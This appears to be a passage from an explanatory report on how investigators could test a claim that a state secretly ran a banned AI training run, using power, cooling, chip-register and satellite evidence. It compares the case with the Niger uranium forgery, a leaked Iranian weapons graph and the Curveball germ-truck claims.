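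### Small or scattered runs

A smaller claim leaves less for investigators to check. The table shows smaller versions of the invented run, still assuming H100s at 35% utilisation over 100 days.

| Alleged run | H100s | IT power | Cooling equipment to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 167,000 | 240 MW | Ten or more large towers, or a couple of hundred chillers |
| 10^26 | 17,000 | 24 MW | Towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building |
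| 10^25 | 1,700 | 2.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's |
| 10^24 | 170 | 0.24 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units |

The hardware in the last row is about 21 servers, which almost any commercial building could power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, and point out that millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of that size. An electricity bill from such a building is consistent with either a banned training run or ordinary office use.

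The proposals that forbid the smallest runs would therefore be the easiest to use for a false accusation, at least as far as physical evidence goes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this problem to grow. As researchers find ways to get the same ability out of less computation, treaties would have to lower their limits, and as they did, finding hidden hardware would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

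Tracking chips works better, because a chip made under supervision stays on the register even if it ends up in a small room. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. With a complete register, an accuser who alleged a run on 170 chips would have to identify those chips. Without one, or for chips sold before the register began, investigators can only report that the physical check cannot test the claim. The accuser then needs other evidence, such as serial numbers or a witness whose account others can test.

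An accuser could also keep the figure of 10^27 and spread it over 34 sites of about 5,000 H100s, each near the limit of what satellite searches can find. Scattering the chips makes each building less conspicuous, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips, the cost of the servers or the total electricity. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

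If the accuser lists the 34 sites, the claim is easier to test than a claim about one site, because a forger has to be right 34 times. But if analysts misread one honest site in 20, even a genuine list would produce one or two mismatches on average. Five or more would occur only about 3% of the time, provided the analysts' mistakes were independent. If the accuser gives no list, investigators can't refute the claim with photographs, but they can still ask how the sites exchanged data, who supplied the chips and why none of the people who installed them has come forward.

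### Hidden underground or under water

When investigators find no cooling towers at the named site, the accuser may answer that the accused state hid them. That is sometimes possible, since Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also estimate that researchers could probably trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

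The invented site is well below the ceiling but 1.7 times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten already call difficult. If the accuser shrinks the hidden site to make it more believable, the run takes longer and the accuser has to change the dates. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would need 167 days instead of 100, and one of 10,000 would need more than four and a half years.

These estimates are uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten say concealment has not been studied enough. The accuser might say its intelligence agency has better ways of finding hidden sites, but others can't give weight to a method they know nothing about.

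A training run would be hard to hide on the seabed. Teague and colleagues studied a hypothetical underwater cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. They assumed sealed capsules of 2 megawatts each, more than anyone has verifiably run under water. Microsoft's largest trial, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kilowatts and no AI accelerators. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan, and its newer site near Shanghai was drawing 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 but is only partly submerged. An invented run of the size Teague and colleagues studied would need 120 of the 2-megawatt capsules, spread over roughly 3 to 11 hectares.

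Teague and colleagues regard repairs as a bigger obstacle than power or cooling. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and cold water is an advantage, but large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, the invented run would have one about every 18 minutes. Not all of them would need a technician, and fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the usual rate. But sealed capsules don't prevent faults in optical links, which technicians on land often fix by unplugging and cleaning a part. Under water, the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep raising capsules.

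Such a site would be hard to find once it was running. Its heat would probably be lost in the natural variation of sea-surface temperature. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, which usually means inside the accused state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.

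Building and repairing the site would be much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same kind of skill as building the capsules, and satellites can watch the shipyards. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions. An accuser who says that the site was under water should therefore be able to name the shipyard, the cable ship or the dates of the repairs. The accuser could reply that the work ended before anyone was watching, but that is a weak excuse for a site that trained a model for 100 days, because such a site would need repairs.

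Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones. Trucks can deliver the machines in normal shipments, technicians can reach them, and a state can pass off digging as mining. An underground site would still need a source of electricity and have to release 290 to 340 megawatts of heat through shafts or into water. With ceilings five metres high, 33,000 square metres of halls would mean removing at least 165,000 cubic metres of rock, unless the state used an existing mine. Archived images could show spoil heaps, vents and fuel deliveries.

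### When the reply makes a claim untestable

A failed search is weaker evidence against a training run if the site would have been well hidden. Suppose investigators would find an openly built site of this size 95% of the time and a well-hidden one 30% of the time. If there was no run, they would correctly find nothing 95% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the charge has a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 5% after a failed search if they assume an open site, but only to 42% if they assume a hidden one.

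This reply is of limited use to the accuser. It stops an empty search from counting against the charge but adds no evidence for it. A state is also less likely to have built a secret underground data centre than an ordinary one, so the charge should start with a lower probability. The accuser also has to give up any evidence that depends on an open site. If it published a satellite image of 200 chillers, it can't later explain their absence by saying that the machines were in a mine.

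The accuser's reply is still testable if it leads to a new prediction. If the accuser says that the halls are under a particular hill and their heat leaves through a particular river, inspectors know where to go and what to measure. If the accuser says only that the site is hidden, a search that finds nothing doesn't count against the claim. A claim can also become untestable gradually, if the accuser responds to each failed search by saying the site is somewhere else, smaller or deeper underground.

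Investigators can guard against this by asking the accuser, before they begin, which findings would lead it to withdraw the charge. A government protecting a real source may be unable to reveal how it knows about a site, but it can usually say where inspectors should look. If it refuses even that, other governments cannot tell a well-hidden data centre from one that never existed. The accused state cannot prove its innocence either, because if it opened one mine to inspectors, it would be asked about the next.

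## What physical checks did in earlier weapons accusations

Three earlier weapons accusations show what happened after someone found a physical contradiction in the evidence. Two concerned Iraq before the American-led invasion of March 2003, and the third concerned Iran in 2012.

### Uranium from Niger

In October 2001 and February 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. The service was widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The second report included the supposed verbatim text of the contract. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded from it that Niger would supply 500 tons of yellowcake, the lightly processed ore used to make reactor fuel and bomb material.

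A week later the American ambassador in Niger, Barbro Owens-Kirkpatrick, wrote in a cable, the State Department's *Niger* (2002), that the report had the officials' names about right. But the report gave Niger's annual output as 4,000 tons, 1,000 more than the mining companies said they had produced in 2001.

An error of a third is large for a country with two uranium mines. But the output figure was only background to the alleged sale, and a clerk might have miscopied it. A suspicious reader could even have taken the extra 1,000 tons for undeclared production, enough to supply the sale twice. Owens-Kirkpatrick did not pursue the discrepancy and asked for "another hard look" at Niger's sales. The report was detailed, and Niger's prime minister had told the Americans the previous September that buyers like Iraq would pay more than France, but added that Niger couldn't sell to them.

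In a memo dated 1 March, *Niger* (2002), the State Department's intelligence analysts argued that a uranium sale to Iraq was unlikely. They wrote that French managers and engineers supervised every stage of the mining, and that Niger's president stood to lose more in foreign aid than Iraq could pay him. Their physical argument was that the sale would require 25 ten-ton trucks to cross at least one border and drive at least 1,000 miles to the sea without anyone noticing.

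The arithmetic doesn't work as it stands, because 25 ten-ton trucks carry 250 tons, and 500 tons would take 50. Censors blacked out words beside "delivered" and "25" in the declassified copy, so the original may have described two convoys, or the analysts may have made a mistake. Their argument holds either way, but it is weaker than it seems. Fifty truckloads spread over a year is about one a week, which is hard to hide but not impossible, and the analysts called it only "very difficult".

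*Niger Uranium* (Cirincione, 2004) makes a stronger case from production figures. Niger produced about 2,900 tons a year, and the French-led consortium that ran the mines sold all of it to its members before it was mined. Five hundred tons would have been about a sixth of a year's output. Iraq also already had more than 500 tons of natural uranium under IAEA seal.

These arguments did change one speech, President George W. Bush's address of 7 October 2002. A draft included the claim that Iraq had tried to buy 500 tons of uranium oxide in Africa. CIA analysts objected, partly because of who controlled the mines, and the White House cut the line after two CIA memos and a telephone call from the agency's director, George Tenet.

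Two days after the speech, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the papers. A State Department analyst thought the validation stamp looked odd. A companion paper described Iraq and Iran, which were bitter enemies, running a joint military campaign from Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst found this "completely implausible", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*. The CIA's weapons analysts didn't obtain copies for months.

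The doubtful papers seem to have helped the story that Iraq sought uranium from Niger. *Niger/Iraq Uranium Story and Joe Wilson* (Ford, 2003), a memo by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, concludes that they gave it "new life". In December 2002 the department published a fact sheet that included the claim. The CIA objected too late for the website to be corrected, but in time for the American ambassador to the UN to drop the claim from a statement. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

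The IAEA recognised the forgery as soon as the United States handed over copies, and on 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Faulty letterheads, wrong titles for officials and a reference to an out-of-date law gave the papers away, and one paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. None of these mistakes concerned mines or trucks. The "verbatim" text that the CIA had received in February 2002 contained similar errors, so a careful reader might have caught them a year sooner.

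The White House withdrew its claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa only in July, after the invasion. The British government stood by its own version, which it said rested on other intelligence. The discovery of the forgery therefore showed that the papers were fake, but it didn't settle whether Iraq had sought the uranium. It didn't identify the forger either, and the FBI was still investigating in autumn 2004.

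### The Iranian graph

On 27 November 2012 the Associated Press (2012) published a graph leaked by officials from an unnamed country critical of Iran, who said it came from Iranian computer simulations of a nuclear weapon. The graph showed a yield of 50 kilotons, more than three times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

One of its two curves showed how much energy the explosion had released, and the other showed its power, the rate at which it released the energy. These quantities depend on each other in the same way as a data centre's electricity bill and its load:

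- energy = average power × time

Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, found that the graph's power and energy curves didn't fit together. According to their figures, quoted by the blog Moon of Alabama (2012), the power should have peaked at about 300 million kilotons a second to match the energy curve, but the graph showed a peak of 17 trillion.

Some experts called this a "nearly million-fold error", but that is wrong, because 17 trillion is about 57,000 times 300 million. Other experts calculated that the power curve implied a yield of nearly two million kilotons, according to the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*. That is 40,000 times the yield shown on the graph and about 35 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded.

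Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012) concluded that AP's "Iranian graph" was the product of sloppy work or a hoax, and that it wouldn't prove a weapons programme even if it were authentic. Making it took little skill. The Arms Control Association's *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* reports that the two physicists and Frank von Hippel of Princeton judged it to be at the level of a graduate or advanced undergraduate course, and that similar diagrams had been in the open literature for years.

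David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, suggested an innocent mistake in the units. If the power axis was really in joules per 10 nanoseconds instead of kilotons per second, the yield would be about 50 kilotons. The size of the error supports him. A kiloton is 4.18 trillion joules, so confusing the two units changes a number by a factor of about 42,000, close to the gap that the experts found. Ten nanoseconds is also a standard unit in weapons physics, called a shake. With Albright's correction, the power peaks at about 400 million kilotons a second, within a factor of 1.4 of what the energy curve requires.

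Diplomats told the Associated Press on 30 November that the IAEA had noticed the flaw soon after it received the graph in 2011. The agency suspected that an Iranian nuclear scientist, Majid Shahriari, had altered the graph to make it easier for officials to understand. It also had a spreadsheet, apparently his, with data that gave a yield of 50 kilotons. The agency could not ask him about either document because assassins had killed him in 2010.

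The spreadsheet would be strong support if it were independent of the graph. But according to Common Dreams (2012), Butt pointed out that somebody could have made it by typing in the graph's data, and Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, agreed.

Albright also argued that the curves had the right shape, because they resembled those in a 1972 paper by scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress responded by plotting both power curves on the same time axis. The Los Alamos curve peaks after three or four shakes, as they would expect of a fission explosion, while the leaked one takes about 13. They accepted that a change of units would fix the original error, but argued that studying the curves could not show who had drawn them, and that even a perfect match with the 1972 paper would not settle whether the graph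 was forged. They were right on the last point, since a forger could have copied the published paper.

Within three days, the critics got officials to admit that the graph was wrong, but the diplomats insisted that it still supported suspicion of Iran when combined with documents they couldn't show. One of them confirmed that the IAEA had relied on the graph in its November 2011 report on Iran. In the passage that Albright thought described the graph, the agency didn't mention any flaw. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, had heard that IAEA staff were also debating whether the graph was genuine.

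### Curveball and the wall

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who reached Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped to build germ factories on trucks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, he named six sites but said he had visited only one, a group of warehouses at Djerf al Nadaf, outside Baghdad, where he said he had helped to assemble a unit in 1997. The Germans worked with him to build a scale model of the site, showing how trucks drove in at one end of a building and out at the other.

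He had named a place, so anyone with old satellite images could check his story. The images showed a wall across the trucks' path that was already there in May 1997. By 2001 two foreign intelligence services had pointed this out to the Americans. CIA analysts set the images aside because they couldn't reconcile them with the rest of his account, which they found plausible and technically accurate.

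Analysts had some reason to discount the wall that satellite images showed across the road. The Iraqis had broken through part of it in 1998 and then rebuilt it, so most of the analysts thought it was temporary. Some speculated that Iraq had put it up to fool American satellites. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme until 1995, when it admitted producing 30,000 litres of germs and toxins. But treating the wall as temporary or a deception made the images useless as a test of Curveball's story. The analysts would have counted a clear road as support for the story, but they did not count the wall as evidence against it.

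The analysts reasoned in the same way when they found nothing. Another source described a transportable germ factory near Baghdad, and when satellites couldn't find it, the analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. In September 2001 the CIA told the defence secretary that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were well hidden.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies declared with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely on the word of the informant Curveball. On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council drawings, rather than photographs, of Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories.

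UN inspectors searched Djerf al Nadaf three days later. (One official account says four, but the UN's list of inspections for 9 February, published in IAEA (2003), doesn't include the site.) They found a solid six-foot wall around most of the warehouse and no garage doors. Samples from the floor and walls contained no trace of germ weapons. On 7 March, two weeks before the invasion, ElBaradei exposed the Niger papers, and the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his teams had repeatedly looked for the germ trucks and found no sign of them.

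American officials still didn't withdraw the claim. When troops found two trailers full of equipment that spring, the CIA called them germ factories in a published paper and said Iraq's explanation that they made hydrogen was a cover story. The agency's survey team later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

By the autumn of 2003 the team had also learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said his germ work began. Travel records later showed that he had been abroad in 1998 when, by his account, an accident at the site killed 12 people. The CIA first questioned him directly in March 2004 and showed him the images. He couldn't explain the wall, and in May the agency recalled his reports.

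### Why early contradictions changed so little

Only the Niger papers turned out to be forgeries, and clerical errors exposed them, not the physical objections.

| Accusation | Physical objection | What was wrong with the evidence | From objection to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger sold uranium to Iraq | Output overstated by a third, 500 tons hard to move (February and March 2002) | Somebody forged the papers | 16 months |
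| Iran simulated a 50-kiloton weapon | Power and energy curves about 50,000-fold apart (2011 inside the IAEA, November 2012 in public) | Probably the wrong unit, author unknown | No withdrawal by early 2013 |
| Iraq built germ factories on trucks | Wall across the trucks' path (2001) | The source made up his story | About three years |

None of the objections was decisive by itself. A false output figure didn't rule out a sale, and a wrong unit didn't rule out a weapons study. The wall came closest, because it contradicted what Curveball claimed to have seen, but analysts could still argue that it was temporary. Investigators should consider such explanations, just as they should consider innocent causes of a mismatch at a data centre. But in Curveball's case, the analysts accepted the explanation without sending anyone to test it.

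Analysts found these excuses more attractive when they already had strong suspicions. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a source is honest, then sees an image of a wall that contradicts the source's account. If the wall is ten times as likely when the source is lying as when he is honest, the analyst's confidence should fall to 47%. If the analyst thinks Iraq often builds decoys, and so judges the wall only twice as likely when the source is lying, it should fall only to 82%.

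In each case the accusers also counted evidence as independent when it might not have been. The CIA's reports of the Niger contract all came from one foreign service, and at least two of them were based on the forged papers. The spreadsheet might have been a copy of the graph. The CIA's chief analyst on Curveball defended him by saying she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and a colleague answered that Curveball had probably found them there too.

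The CIA also told the Germans that three or four other sources supported Curveball. Three of them were frauds, according to the Los Angeles Times. The DIA had warned about one of them in May 2002 but hadn't attached the warning to his original report, so the report reappeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech.

The doubts often stayed with people who had no power over the decision. State Department analysts doubted the Niger papers in October 2002, and the CIA officers who first received copies didn't keep them. CIA officers who dealt with the Germans say they warned their superiors that Curveball might be a fabricator, but Tenet denies receiving such warnings, and Powell says nobody told him.

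People who admitted the error also suffered for it. A CIA analyst who had championed Curveball went to Iraq, found out that Curveball was a liar and told headquarters. His office director accused him of "making waves", and the agency moved him to another post.

The objections had the most effect when they reached someone still editing a speech, because deleting a claim from a draft is much easier than retracting it in public. The White House removed the uranium claim from Bush's October speech before he gave it, and Powell left it out of his because of similar doubts. But the claim returned in Bush's January speech because nobody made sure that the writers knew why it had been cut in October.

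### What carries over to data centres

Curveball's story and the accusation against the invented site both name a place and a date, so an archived image can show that the place was different from the description. The CIA was also impressed that other buildings he described existed where he said they did. A sceptical officer replied that this showed only that he had been there, and was not evidence of germ weapons. An accuser who described a real data centre accurately would gain credibility in the same way, even though the description would show only knowledge of the site.

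Another dispute about Iraq, over aluminium tubes, shows how a lawful data centre could be falsely accused. The CIA and the DIA decided that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, partly because their dimensions were consistent with an old Iraqi design, but the tubes were actually for rockets. According to *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, inspectors worked out the likely purpose by examining small rockets and Iraq's purchase records, factories, tests and stockpiles. The equivalent evidence at a data centre would be the register of chip activity and the customers' bills.

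The comparison with Iraq fails because the invented site is vastly larger than a mobile germ factory. A factory that fits on a truck leaves almost nothing for a satellite to find, so "it's well hidden" was a possible answer. No reading of a photograph can explain a couple of hundred missing chillers. A physical objection to the invented run could therefore be far stronger than any raised against the claims about Iraq.

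Supply figures were a better check on uranium than they would be on chips. Niger had two mines under one operator, and the alleged sale would have taken a sixth of their output. The millions of AI chips without a known owner could easily include those in the alleged cluster.

The graph is the closest parallel to a forged operations log. A log that gave the site's average load as 240 megawatts and its use over the 100 days as 24 gigawatt-hours would contradict itself, because that load would use about 580 gigawatt-hours. The logged total is too low by a factor of 24, so the writer may have mistaken one hour's use for a day's. The error would show carelessness, but investigators still wouldn't know whether the writer worked for the accused state or the accuser.

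Secrecy might matter less today. In 2001, intelligence agencies held both the images of the wall and Curveball's description, so no outsider could compare them. Now anyone can buy an image of a named site and compare it with the accusation, provided that the accuser publishes what it says is there. Critics of the Iranian graph could work quickly because a news agency had printed it. Publication doesn't guarantee speed, though. It took 11 months for anyone to publicly use the decisive MH17 image.

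Inspectors in Iraq also had legal authority to enter the warehouse, whereas no international body has the right to enter an accused data centre. The UN's Team Bravo searched the warehouse, at Djerf al Nadaf, in three and a half hours. The US government had both the inspectors' findings and its own satellite images, but it went to war without withdrawing the claim.
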